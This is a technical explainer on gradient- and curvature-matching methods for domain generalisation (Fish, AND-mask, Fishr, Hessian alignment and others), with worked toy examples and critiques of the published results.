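Shi and colleagues reward the inner product instead. Their objective, inter-domain gradient matching, subtracts the average inner product over all pairs of domains from the average loss:

$$\hat L(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}G_i\cdot G_j.$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the size of the reward. A model that fits the training domains perfectly gets no reward, because its gradients are zero and so is their inner product. A model with a somewhat higher training loss can therefore score better on the objective if its gradients on different domains point in similar directions.

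The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of domains, but we don't need to compute each pair's inner product separately. The sum of the inner products over all pairs is half of $\|\sum_iG_i\|^2-\sum_i\|G_i\|^2$. In the two-parameter example this is half of $5-7$, which is again −1.

An inner product also grows with the length of the gradients, so minimising the objective can move the parameters away from their ideal values. Suppose a model has one parameter and two domains, with losses $L_1=\theta^2/2$ and $L_2=3\theta^2/2$, so that $\theta=0$ is ideal for both. The average loss is $\theta^2$ and the inner product is $3\theta^2$, which gives the objective $(1-3\gamma)\theta^2$. If $\gamma$ is above 1/3, the objective keeps falling as the parameter moves away from 0. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they met the same problem of exploding gradients and used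 a normalised inner product, which removes the effect of length.

### Fish: taking the domains one after another

Direct optimisation needs second derivatives, as IGA does. Shi and colleagues avoid them with an algorithm called Fish, in which each update has four steps:

1. Make a copy $\tilde\theta$ of the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Put the training domains in random order.
3. For each domain in turn, draw a small batch, compute its gradient at the copy's current position, and move the copy by a step of size $\alpha$.
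4. Move the original parameters part of the way towards the copy: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$.

No step in this list mentions an inner product. It comes from the order of the steps, since the copy has already moved for one domain when the next domain's gradient is computed. Take two domains and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their batch gradients at the starting point. After the first step, the copy has moved by $-\alpha g_1$. A Taylor expansion gives the second domain's gradient at the new position as

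$$\tilde g_2= g_2-\alpha H_2g_1+\mathcal O(\alpha^2).$$

The total movement is then

$$\theta-\tilde\theta=\alpha(g_1+g_2)-\alpha^2H_2g_1+\mathcal O(\alpha^3).$$

In the opposite order, the second-order term is $H_1g_2$ instead of $H_2g_1$. Both orders are equally likely, so on average the term is $\tfrac12(H_2G_1+H_1G_2)$. By the product rule, this is half the gradient of $G_1\cdot G_2$. The expected movement is therefore

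$$\mathbb E[\theta-\tilde\theta]=\alpha(G_1+G_2)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\nabla(G_1\cdot G_2)+\mathcal O(\alpha^3).$$

Each update moves the parameters in the direction opposite to this expression. The first term lowers the losses on the two domains, as in ERM, and the second raises the inner product of their average gradients. With more than two domains, the second term includes every pair of domains.

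The formula holds for the one-parameter losses above. At $\theta=1$ the gradients are 1 and 3, so with $\alpha=0.1$, taking both steps with these gradients would move the parameter by 0.40. Fish moves the copy to 0.9 for the first domain and then by $0.1\times2.7$ to 0.63 for the second, a total movement of 0.37. The formula gives the same value, $0.40-0.005\times6=0.37$. The example also shows that Fish inherits the reward for long gradients, although only as a small correction when $\alpha$ is small.

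Fish adapts Reptile, an algorithm from meta-learning, the study of models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Reptile takes its successive steps on batches from the same task and so raises agreement within a task, while Fish raises agreement between domains. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Fish ran about ten times faster than direct optimisation, but unlike direct optimisation it does not let the user set $\gamma$ separately. Shi and colleagues derived a variant that does, but changing $\gamma$ made little difference in their tests.

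The inner loop becomes long when there are many domains, so on large datasets Shi and colleagues sampled five or ten domains for each update and often started from a model already trained with ERM. They acknowledge that Fish struggles to outperform ERM on datasets with very many domains.

### The four-feature example

Shi and colleagues tested Fish on their toy dataset, which has four binary features. The first feature predicts the label in every domain, while each of the others predicts it in only one domain.

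| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weights on the four features | Constant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Fish and direct gradient matching (same results) | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | −0.4 |

The gradients at the start of training show why the inner product favours the first feature. For a linear model with cross-entropy loss and all weights at zero, the gradients with respect to the four weights and the constant term are

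$$G_1=(-0.18,\,-0.20,\,0,\,0,\,0.07),\qquad G_2=(-0.18,\,0,\,-0.20,\,0,\,0.07).$$

The second feature is always off in the second domain, so its gradient there is zero, and the same is true of the third feature in the first domain. The inner product therefore comes entirely from the first feature and the constant term.

The example also supports the objection to IGA. As ERM training continues, the model can approach the correct probabilities for every type of example in both training domains. The gradients for both domains then approach zero, and so does IGA's penalty, even though the model fails on the test domain. V-REx and group DRO with domains as groups would not help either, because the two training domains mirror each other and have equal losses.

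The example is weaker evidence against ERM than the table suggests. The first ERM step from zero changes the four weights and the constant term in the proportions 0.18, 0.10, 0.10, 0 and −0.07. A model with those weights predicts 1 whenever the first feature is on, so it is already right on 93% of the examples in every domain. ERM fails here only if training continues. Accuracy on held-out data from the training domains would not reveal this failure, because the later model would score 97%, higher than both the early model and Fish.

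The published weights also fit the accuracies poorly. With a cut-off at zero, an example in which only the first feature is on scores $2.8-2.7=0.1$ under the ERM weights and is labelled 1, but an accuracy of 97% requires the label 0.

The comparison between the inner product and the distance reverses on Colored MNIST. Suppose a linear model receives only colour and shape, each coded as +1 or −1. Colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of digits in one training domain and 90% in the other, while shape does so for 75% in both. At zero weights, the gradient with respect to the colour and shape weights is (−0.30, −0.25) in the first domain and (−0.40, −0.25) in the second. Colour supplies about two thirds of the inner product because it helps in both domains, so the inner product favours colour over shape at this point. The squared distance between the gradients is 0.01 and comes entirely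 from colour. Gradient matching thus suits shifts in which each training domain has its own spurious features. When the same spurious feature helps in all training domains to different degrees, the distance between gradients is the better signal, at least early in training.

### AND-mask: updating only where signs agree

*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz et al., 2020) compares learning from several domains to learning chess from two second-hand puzzle books. The solutions are marked with red arrows in one book and written in by hand in the other. A reader can solve every puzzle in both by following each book's own markings, but only a reader who has learned chess can solve the puzzles in a third book. Averaging gradients across domains similarly allows a model to combine patterns specific to each domain, because a pattern that lowers the loss in only one domain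 still contributes to the average.

Their remedy is based on the curvature of the losses. Suppose two domains share a minimum, and near it the curvature in some direction is 1 for one domain and 0.05 for the other. Ordinary training moves in that direction at a speed set by the arithmetic mean, 0.525. Using the geometric mean, about 0.22, would slow movement in directions where the domains' curvatures differ. If the Hessians are diagonal with positive entries, using the geometric mean of the curvatures is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the gradients for each parameter.

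A geometric mean of gradients is awkward in practice. It has no definition when the signs differ, and a single zero stops all movement. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's gradient, which removes most of the difference between the two means except where the result is zero. Parascandolo and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary average and multiply it by a mask:

$$M_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\big|\sum_{d=1}^{m}\mathrm{sign}(G_{d,j})\big|\ge\tau m,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

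Here $G_{d,j}$ is the gradient of domain $d$ for parameter $j$, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. With ten domains, at least eight gradients must have the same sign when $\tau=0.6$, and all ten must when $\tau=1$. The method, called AND-mask, needs no second derivatives, and its computing time scales with the number of examples as it does in ordinary gradient descent.

AND-mask assumes that one mechanism links images to labels in every domain and that spurious features produce conflicting gradients across domains. The four-feature example fits this assumption. With $\tau=1$ and zero starting weights, the mask keeps the weights on the second and third features at zero, since each has a zero gradient in one domain. The model learns only from the first feature and reaches 93% in every domain.

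Colored MNIST is an exception, because the mask only slightly reduces the model's reliance on colour. If a model sees only colour, ordinary training on equal-sized domains stops when the model gives the label that colour suggests a probability of 0.85, which is how often that label is correct on average across the two domains. With the mask, training stops at 0.80, because beyond that point the two domains' gradients have opposite signs.

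The method can also treat each image as its own domain. Parascandolo and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Ordinary networks can memorise such labels, but training with the mask did not converge because no pattern linked the images to their labels.

### Dead zones and SAND-mask

If the signs of $m$ gradients were random and independent, they would all agree with probability $2^{1-m}$, which is 25% for three domains and 0.2% for ten. Parascandolo and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the probability that random gradients pass the mask falls exponentially with the number of domains. In *SAND-mask*, Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) use the same calculation to criticise the requirement of full agreement, because most combinations of signs then leave a parameter without any update.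 They call the regions where this happens dead zones. Real gradients are not random, so the calculation does not show how large the dead zones are during training.

The convergence guarantee for AND-mask shows only that the masked gradient becomes small at some point during training. This can happen at parameter values where the domains' gradients disagree and each domain's loss could still fall.

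Shahtalebi and colleagues looked for these effects on Spirals, a synthetic dataset from the AND-mask paper, using 20 random seeds. Accuracy depended strongly on momentum, the running average of past gradients that many optimisers add to each step, and AND-mask failed to solve the task without it. Momentum keeps a parameter moving after the mask has set its current gradient to zero. Accuracy also varied with the starting weights and fell when they added noise to the invariant features. AND-mask is sensitive to noise because it compares only the signs of the gradients. A mask that requires full agreement lets through gradients of 5, 4 and 0.001, but blocks them if noise changes the 0.001 to −0.001.

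SAND-mask replaces AND-mask's choice between 0 and 1 with a continuous weight for each parameter. The weight depends on how far the domains' gradients agree in size as well as in sign. Gradients of 5 and 0.1 have the same sign, so AND-mask applies their average in full, but SAND-mask gives the average a lower weight because the gradients differ in size.

SAND-mask's weight also changes during training without a preset schedule. Methods such as V-REx often start with a small penalty and increase it sharply at a chosen step, but there is no reliable way to choose that step without test data. In a two-parameter example, both domains share a shallow minimum. One domain also has a deep minimum where the other has a low peak, so the average loss has a minimum there too. SAND-mask's updates led to the shared minimum without the large dead zone that AND-mask produced.

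However, matching gradient sizes also assumes that a useful feature produces gradients of similar size in every domain. A feature may help in two domains but be common in one and rare in the other, in which case its gradients differ in size.

### Gradient surgery

Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery*, hypothesise that conflicting gradients carry information about individual domains that is irrelevant to the others, including the test domain. They adapt an approach from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks whose gradients may conflict.

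Mansilla and colleagues' Agr-Sum rule adds up the domains' gradients for each parameter where all the signs agree and uses zero elsewhere. It gives (2, 0) for the two-parameter example. The rule is the same as AND-mask with full agreement, except that it sums the gradients instead of averaging them. Mansilla and colleagues acknowledged the similarity in a later revision of their paper.

Agr-Rand is meant to keep parameters from getting stuck. Where the signs conflict, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the average absolute value of the agreed coordinates. In the example, the first coordinate is 2 and the second is random with a standard deviation of 2. Each randomly updated parameter therefore moves about as far as one whose signs agree. This can move a parameter out of a dead zone, but when most signs conflict, most of the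 update is noise.

They compared these rules with PCGrad, an existing method for multi-task learning that changes a gradient only when its inner product with another is negative:

$$G_i\leftarrow G_i-\frac{G_i\cdot G_j}{\|G_j\|^2}\,G_j.$$

This removes the part of $G_i$ that points against $G_j$. In the example, $G_1$ becomes (1.5, 1.5) and $G_2$ becomes (1.2, −0.6), so their average is (1.35, 0.45). A step along this average with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the two losses by about $2.25\eta$ and $0.9\eta$, compared with $2\eta$ and $0.5\eta$ for ERM. PCGrad therefore keeps much of the movement that a sign mask would discard in the coordinate where the original gradients have opposite signs.

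All three rules need a separate gradient for each domain, so they take more computation as the number of domains grows. The increase is small with three training domains, as in Mansilla and colleagues' experiments, but not with hundreds. The hypothesis that conflicting gradients come from domain-specific features is open to doubt too, because they may also come from a useful feature that the model has already learned for one domain and overshot for another.

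### Gradient-Guided Annealing

Ballas and Diou (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization*, change the parameter values from which training continues, leaving the loss and the gradient unchanged. Since well-tuned ERM is often competitive with specialised methods, they suppose that the ordinary loss already has minima that generalise well, and that early training determines which minimum the model reaches.

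Gradient-Guided Annealing (GGA) begins with a pretrained network and a short period of ordinary training. It then carries out the following search at each of about 100 training steps:

1. Draw a batch from every training domain and compute the loss and the cosine between each pair of domain gradients. The lowest cosine is the agreement score.
2. Add a random number between $-\rho$ and $\rho$ to every parameter, and compute the loss and the score again on the same batch.
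3. Keep the new parameters if the score is higher and the loss has not risen by 0.1 or more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a total of 250 candidates, and then take an ordinary gradient step from the last parameters kept.

After this phase, training continues as in ERM. Ballas and Diou describe the chosen points as having a lower loss, but the rule in their algorithm allows small increases. Each accepted candidate becomes the new reference, so these increases can add up.

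A synthetic example with two features illustrates the intended effect. The two classes differ only in the first feature, with centres at −2.5 and 2.5. The domains differ only in the second, with centres at −2.5 and 2.5 for the two training domains and −7.5 for the test domain. A flexible logistic model trained by ERM from one starting point used both features and failed on the test domain. With GGA, the model relied mostly on the first feature and generalised, though its training loss was slightly higher. Ballas and Diou chose the starting point to illustrate the failure, so the example does not show how often ERM fails.

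GGA needs about six times as many gradient computations as ERM, although its search takes place in only 2% of the training steps. The search tries 250 candidates at each of 100 steps, so it computes every domain's gradient 25,000 times, while a full run on most of the paper's datasets has 5,000 ordinary steps. GGA does not change the amount of computation needed for predictions on new images.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Larger changes to the parameters or a later search reduced accuracy, and very small changes had almost no effect. Ballas and Diou used different search periods for different datasets, and give both 0.0005 and 0.00005 as the best value of $\rho$. They also report that the method depends on batch size. This is plausible because each search step compares candidates on one small batch, and may select parameters whose gradients agree only on those images.

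### Pareto Optimality Gradient Matching

In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) criticise Fish for visiting the domains in sequence. When the domains differ greatly, the copy moves towards one domain and then another, and the direction of the whole update fluctuates. On Colored MNIST and PACS, they found that the angles between Fish's update and each domain's gradient varied considerably during training, with no significant improvement over ERM.

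Their method, Pareto Optimality Gradient Matching, trains a separate copy of the model on each domain, always from the same starting point. The total movement of copy $i$, written as a sum of gradients, is $h_i$, and the average of these movements is $h_{\mathrm{ERM}}$. The method then looks for an update $h$ that is good for the domain it helps least, without moving too far from the average:

$$\max_h\ \min_i\ h_i\cdot h\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\|h-h_{\mathrm{ERM}}\|^2\le\kappa\,\|h_{\mathrm{ERM}}\|^2.$$

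This has the same form as group DRO, but it optimises for the domain whose loss would fall least instead of the one with the highest loss. The constant $\kappa$ sets the permitted distance from the average, and $\kappa=0$ gives ERM.

The solution adds a weighted mixture of the domains' movements to $h_{\mathrm{ERM}}$, so the method only has to find one weight per domain. In the two-parameter example with $\kappa=1$, the weights are 1/6 for domain 1 and 5/6 for domain 2, and the mixture is (1, −0.5). Adding it to the ERM step (1, 0.5) gives (2, 0), which lowers both losses by about $2\eta$. Doubling the ERM step, which is also within the permitted distance, would lower the loss by about $4\eta$ on domain 1 and $\eta$ on domain 2. The step (2, 0) has the same direction as the sign mask's step, but it comes from balancing the domains' gains rather than discarding a coordinate.

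Do and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids second derivatives and that its computation scales with $2m$ rather than with the number of pairs of domains, $m(m-1)/2$. Avoiding second derivatives is a clear advantage over direct gradient matching, although Fish avoids them too. The change in scaling saves nothing with five or fewer training domains, as in all the DomainBed datasets they used, and the formula for the sum over pairs already avoids computing each pair separately.

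Do and colleagues' theoretical bound applies to test domains that are mixtures of the training domains. This assumption is doubtful for a dataset such as PACS, since no mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons produces a set of sketches. They acknowledge that very large models may exceed the available memory, and that a single weight per domain can change the length of that domain's movement but not its direction. They used data from the test domain to choose the settings for their headline accuracies.

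## Matching gradient variance and curvature across domains

IGA, Fish and AND-mask all compare one average gradient per domain, so they ignore differences between the gradients of individual images within a domain. Suppose four images from one domain each have a gradient of 1 for some parameter, and four images from another have gradients of 5, −3, 5 and −3. Both averages are 1, so none of these methods detects a conflict, even though the images in the second domain push the parameter in opposite directions.

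A classifier that uses only colour on Colored MNIST shows why this matters. Suppose it has a constant term and one weight for colour, coded as +1 or −1, and both colours are equally common. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in one training domain and 80% in the other, so ordinary training again gives the label that colour suggests a probability of 0.85. An image's gradient for the constant term is the predicted probability of label 1 minus the actual label (0 or 1), so its size is 0.15 when colour agrees with the label and 0.85 when it does not.

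| Quantity | 90% domain | 80% domain |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Average gradient, constant term | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient, colour weight | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the gradients, constant term | 0.0925 | 0.1625 |
| Variance of the gradients, colour weight | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Curvature of the loss, either parameter | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

The gradient for the constant term has the same mean in both domains, but its variance is about 76% larger in the 80% domain. A classifier that used only shape would have equal values for the two domains in every row, because shape predicts the label equally well in both.

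### Fishr: matching the variances

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, penalise differences between these variances. If $g_{d,i}$ is the gradient of the loss on image $i$ of domain $d$, the domain's variance vector is

$$v_d=\frac{1}{n_d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_d}(g_{d,i}-G_d)^2.$$

The square applies to each parameter separately, so $v_d$ contains one variance per parameter. With $\bar v$ as the mean of these vectors over the domains, the objective is

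$$\frac1m\sum_{d=1}^{m}L_d(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{d=1}^{m}\|v_d-\bar v\|^2.$$

For the colour classifier, each variance lies 0.035 from its mean, so the penalty is $0.035^2+0.035^2\approx0.0025$. With $\lambda=1000$, the default in the DomainBed experiments, this adds about 2.5 to an average loss of 0.42. The shape classifier has a higher loss, 0.56, but no penalty.

In those experiments, Ramé and colleagues compute the variances only for the classifier, the network's final linear layer, because their hardware's memory could not hold each image's gradients for all the parameters of a ResNet-50. The classifier for PACS has only 14,343 parameters, and training with Fishr takes 2.7% longer than with ERM.

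The penalty still changes the earlier layers, because the classifier's gradients depend on the features it receives. In the colour example, the variances for the colour weight stay at 0.09 and 0.16 whatever value the weight takes, so only a change to the feature itself can make them equal.

It may also be better to leave the gradients of the earlier layers out of the comparison, because those layers may need to respond differently to photographs and drawings, whose pixels have little in common. An experiment with IGA on OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of object in four styles, supports this. With settings chosen on data from the test domain, accuracy was 56.9% when IGA compared gradients for the whole network and 67.2% when it compared only those of the classifier. ERM scored 66.4%.

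Fishr has two further components. The penalty starts only after a warm-up period of ordinary training, and a moving average over past batches makes the variance estimates less noisy. These components matter when comparing variances with average gradients. On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, again with settings chosen on test-domain data, the mean accuracy over the three domains was:

| Gradients compared, classifier only | Without warm-up or moving average | With both |
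|---|---|---|
| Average gradients (IGA) | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| Gradient variances (Fishr) | 58.6% | 68.8% |

ERM scored 57.8%, and matching both gradient averages and variances scored 70.7%. Matching variances worked better than matching averages, but most of Fishr's gain over ERM depended on the warm-up and moving average.

Fishr also reached 93% in the training and test domains of Shi and colleagues' four-feature dataset, but its penalty does not rule out the solution that ERM approaches there. Once a model gives the correct probability for every type of example, only the examples with just the first feature on still have nonzero gradients. These examples are identical in both training domains, so all the gradient variances match even though the model fails on the test domain. Fishr's 93% may therefore depend on when training stops, as ERM's accuracy does.

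### From the inconsistency score to matched losses

The theoretical argument for Fishr starts from a measure of inconsistency that Parascandolo and colleagues proposed alongside AND-mask. For parameters $\theta^*$ at the end of training, it is

$$\mathcal I^{\epsilon}(\theta^*)=\max_{A,B}\ \max_{\theta\in N_A^{\epsilon}}\ |L_B(\theta)-L_A(\theta^*)|.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are training domains, and $N_A^{\epsilon}$ is the set of parameter values reachable from $\theta^*$ along a path on which the loss on domain $A$ never changes by more than $\epsilon$. The score is high when a parameter change that barely affects the loss on one domain gives a very different loss on another.

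Ramé and colleagues simplify the score by assuming that $\theta^*$ is a minimum for every domain, that each loss is quadratic around it with positive curvature in all directions, and that $\epsilon$ is small. The score then becomes

$$\max_{A,B}\left(L_B(\theta^*)-L_A(\theta^*)+\max_{\frac12 u^\top H_Au\le\epsilon}\tfrac12u^\top H_Bu\right),$$

where $u=\theta-\theta^*$ is the change in the parameters. The first part is the difference between the two domains' losses. If the Hessians are also diagonal, the second part is $\epsilon$ times the largest ratio between a curvature in $B$ and the corresponding curvature in $A$.

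For example, suppose a model has one parameter, domain $A$ has a loss of 0.3 and a curvature of 0.05, and domain $B$ has a loss of 0.5 and a curvature of 1. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the parameter can move by 0.63 before the loss on $A$ rises by 0.01. The same movement raises the loss on $B$ by 0.2. The score is therefore 0.4, half from the difference in losses and half from the difference in curvature. If the two domains had equal losses and equal curvatures, the score would be 0.01.

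Fishr's link to the losses is exact for the constant term of a two-class classifier if the gradients are not centred on their mean. The average squared gradient is then the mean squared error of the predictions, so matching it across domains works like V-REx with squared error as the loss. For the other parameters, each squared error is weighted by the square of a feature. If the features are binary, Fishr matches the errors on images that share a feature, which is a finer comparison than V-REx makes. Fishr presumably shares V-REx's weakness when one domain has more label noise than the others.

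### Gradient variance as a stand-in for curvature

Three approximations link the gradient covariance to the Hessian. The Hessian is close to the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Replacing those labels with the true ones gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which is proportional to the gradient covariance when the average gradient is zero. Fishr keeps only the diagonal of the covariance, which contains the variances.

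Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that the step from predicted to true labels is not fully justified in theory, because it requires the predictions to approach the true label probabilities. The colour classifier does not meet this condition in either domain, since it predicts 0.85 where the correct values are 0.9 and 0.8. The variances for the constant term are therefore 0.0925 and 0.1625, while the curvature is 0.1275 in both domains. Fishr penalises the use of colour here because the variance differs from the curvature.

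In a network trained by ERM on Colored MNIST, the cosine between the gradient variances and the diagonal of the Hessian was above 0.996 in both domains. But a cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors, so it would still be close to 1 if the variances were a little below the curvatures in one domain and a little above them in the other, as in the colour example.

Direct measurements are better evidence. Ramé and colleagues compared the two training domains at the end of training on Colored MNIST:

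| Squared difference between the domains | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.00004 |
| Losses | 0.01 | 0.000004 |
| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.0003 |

In this experiment, then, matching the variances did bring the losses and curvatures together.

The other assumptions are harder to defend. The domains share a minimum if the features are invariant, but not if the model still relies on colour, because the best colour weight then differs between domains. The analysis is therefore more accurate for the invariant model that Fishr is meant to produce than for the colour-reliant model it has to correct. Ignoring the off-diagonal entries seems to matter less, because matching the full covariance in the classifier gave almost the same test accuracy on Colored MNIST (69.1%) as matching the variances alone (69.5%).

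The inconsistency score also depends on ratios of curvatures, whereas Fishr penalises squared differences. Curvatures of 1 and 0.05 have the same ratio as curvatures of 0.02 and 0.001, but a squared difference 2,500 times as large. Fishr may therefore do little to reduce large inconsistencies in flat directions.

### Matching Hessians directly

Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, compare the Hessians themselves, again only for the classifier. Their theory uses the transfer measure, which describes how badly a classifier that is nearly optimal on a source domain $S$ can do on a target domain $T$:

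$$\mathrm T(S\|T)=\sup_{\theta\in\Gamma}\Big[\big(L_T(\theta)-L_T^*\big)-\big(L_S(\theta)-L_S^*\big)\Big].$$

The set $\Gamma$ contains all classifiers whose loss on $S$ is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, and $L_S^*$ and $L_T^*$ are the lowest losses in that set. Suppose both domains have the same best classifier and both losses have a curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. A classifier in $\Gamma$ then lies at most a distance $r$ from the best one, where $r^2=2\epsilon/\mu$, and

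$$\mathrm T(S\|T)\le\tfrac12r^2\,\|H_T-H_S\|_2+o(r^2).$$

The norm is the largest change in curvature in any direction. The published theorem sets $r$ itself equal to $2\epsilon/\mu$, but the proof supports this version. With curvatures of 0.05 on the source and 1 on the target, and $\epsilon=0.01$, the bound is $\tfrac12\times0.4\times0.95=0.19$, which equals the difference between a rise of 0.2 on the target and 0.01 on the source.

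The target domain's Hessian is unavailable during training, so Hemati and colleagues penalise the spread of the training domains' Hessians around their mean. This helps only if the target's curvature resembles that of the training domains. An ordinary linear classifier with cross-entropy can also fail to meet the requirement of positive curvature, because its loss can be flat in some directions. Adding a penalty on the squared norm of the weights fixes this.

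The Hessian for one image has a simple form. If $z$ is the vector of features that the classifier receives and $p$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, the Hessian for the classifier's weights is

$$H=\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)\otimes zz^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole second matrix. Matching Hessians thus matches combinations of predictions and products of features. Hemati and colleagues use this to explain CORAL, an older method that matches the covariance of the features across domains, as an approximate form of Hessian matching.

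The formula for the Hessian does not contain the true label, so the Hessian may stay the same when only the relation between a feature and the label changes. This happens with the colour classifier, and a penalty on Hessians alone would not discourage it from using colour. Gradients depend on the label through the prediction error. Hemati and colleagues match both gradients and Hessians, but in the colour example only the gradient part of such a penalty has any effect.

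Two methods avoid computing the full Hessian. One uses products of the Hessian and the gradient, and the other uses Hutchinson's method, which estimates the Hessian by random sampling.

### Closed-Form Moment Alignment

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, extend the theory to several training domains and to cases without a shared best classifier. They choose a compromise classifier $\theta^*$ and define each domain's gap, $\Delta_d$, as its loss at $\theta^*$ minus its lowest possible loss. Their bound on the transfer measure is

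$$\frac12\max_{i\ne j}\Big(\Delta_j-\Delta_i+r\,\|G_j-G_i\|+\tfrac12r^2\,\|H_j-H_i\|_F\Big)+o(r^2),$$

with gradients and Hessians taken at $\theta^*$. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

This gives three kinds of method a place in one scheme:

- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every domain. Its usual penalty is the average squared length of the domains' gradients for the classifier. Small gradients also differ little from one another.
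- Gradient matching, as in IGA, reduces the differences $\|G_j-G_i\|$.
- Hessian matching reduces the differences $\|H_j-H_i\|_F$. It is the only one of the three that still matters, up to second order, when all domains share a best classifier, because the gaps and gradients are then zero.

The IRM and IGA penalties can be equal. In the colour example, the domains' gradients are −0.05 and 0.05 for the colour weight and zero for the constant term. Their mean is zero, so their average squared length equals their variance, and both penalties are 0.0025. The penalties are also equal at any minimum of the equally weighted average loss if IGA uses only the classifier's gradients.

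The bound assumes that the test domain is a mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues argue that this generally holds because a mixture of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But those Gaussians can be chosen freely, whereas the components here are a few fixed training domains. The reversed colours in the test domain of Colored MNIST violate the assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the assumption may not hold or may be impossible to check.

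Their algorithm, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), minimises the average of

$$L_d+\alpha\,\|G_d-\bar G\|^2+\beta\,\|H_d-\bar H\|_F^2$$

over the training domains. It computes the classifier's gradients and Hessians from formulas like the one above, without extra passes through the network. For $C$ classes and $k$ features, however, the Hessian has $(kC)^2$ entries. A slower version of the algorithm stores only the two smaller matrices for each image and works out the distances from pairs of them.

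On PACS, a training step took 0.36 seconds with ERM, 0.73 with the faster version of CMA, 1.17 with the slower version and 7.33 with Hutchinson's method. The faster version needed about 75 GB of memory for the 65 classes of OfficeHome and did not fit on one graphics processor. The slower version needed less than 14 GB.

As evidence for the theory, Chen and colleagues show that the Hessian penalty fell sharply and worst-group accuracy rose on CelebA when they switched on the matching terms. But they switched on the gradient and Hessian terms at the same step, so either could have caused the rise in accuracy. They present CMA as support for the common scheme and do not claim that it is more accurate than earlier methods.

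### SAGE: gradient disagreement and flatness

Curvatures that match across domains can be high or low. On Colored MNIST, Fishr found a rather sharp minimum, while ERM generalised worse despite finding a flat one, where small changes to the parameters hardly raise the loss. A separate line of research seeks flat minima. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (Ballas and Diou, 2026) combines flatness with gradient alignment.

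Their theorem treats the $m$ training domains as independent draws from one distribution over domains. Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss over that whole distribution, $\theta^*$ its minimum and $\hat\theta$ the minimum of the average training loss. Let $\xi$ be random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter, such as noise from the optimiser. The expected excess loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[R(\hat\theta+\xi)\big]-R(\theta^*)=\frac{1}{2m}\mathrm{tr}\big(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g\big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)+\mathcal O(m^{-3/2})+\mathcal O(\sigma^3).$$

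Here $\bar H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\theta^*$, $\Sigma_g$ is the covariance of the domains' average gradients there, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the alignment term and the second is the curvature term.

With a single parameter of curvature $h$ and gradient variance $s^2$, the two terms are $s^2/(2mh)$ and $\sigma^2h/2$. For three domains, $s^2=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, they are:

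| Curvature | Alignment term | Curvature term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.0005 | 1.67 |
| 5.8 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.05 | 0.067 |

When the curvature is low, small differences between domains move the training minimum a long way. Its typical distance from $\theta^*$ is about 5.8 when the curvature is 0.1 and 0.058 when the curvature is 10. Higher curvature reduces this shift but makes random noise increase the loss more. The best curvature in this example is about 5.8, so flattening the minimum helps only when the curvature is above that value.

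Ballas and Diou also give a counterexample to the idea that controlling one term controls the other. Each domain has the loss $\tfrac12\theta^\top A\theta+b_d^\top\theta$, where the vectors $b_d$ average to zero. The matrix $A$ alone determines the curvature, and the vectors $b_d$ alone determine how much the gradients disagree. Consider two parameters with the same curvature in each direction:

- With a curvature of 0.05 and $b_d=(0,\pm1)$, $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)$ is only 0.1, but $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g)$ is 20.
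- With a curvature of 5 and $b_d=(\pm0.71,0)$, $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H)$ is 10 and $\mathrm{tr}(\bar H^{-1}\Sigma_g)$ is 0.1.

So neither quantity limits the other. All domains also have the same Hessian in both cases, so Hessian matching would have no effect. The counterexample shows that the two terms are independent. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because a method that targets one term might still lower both on real images.

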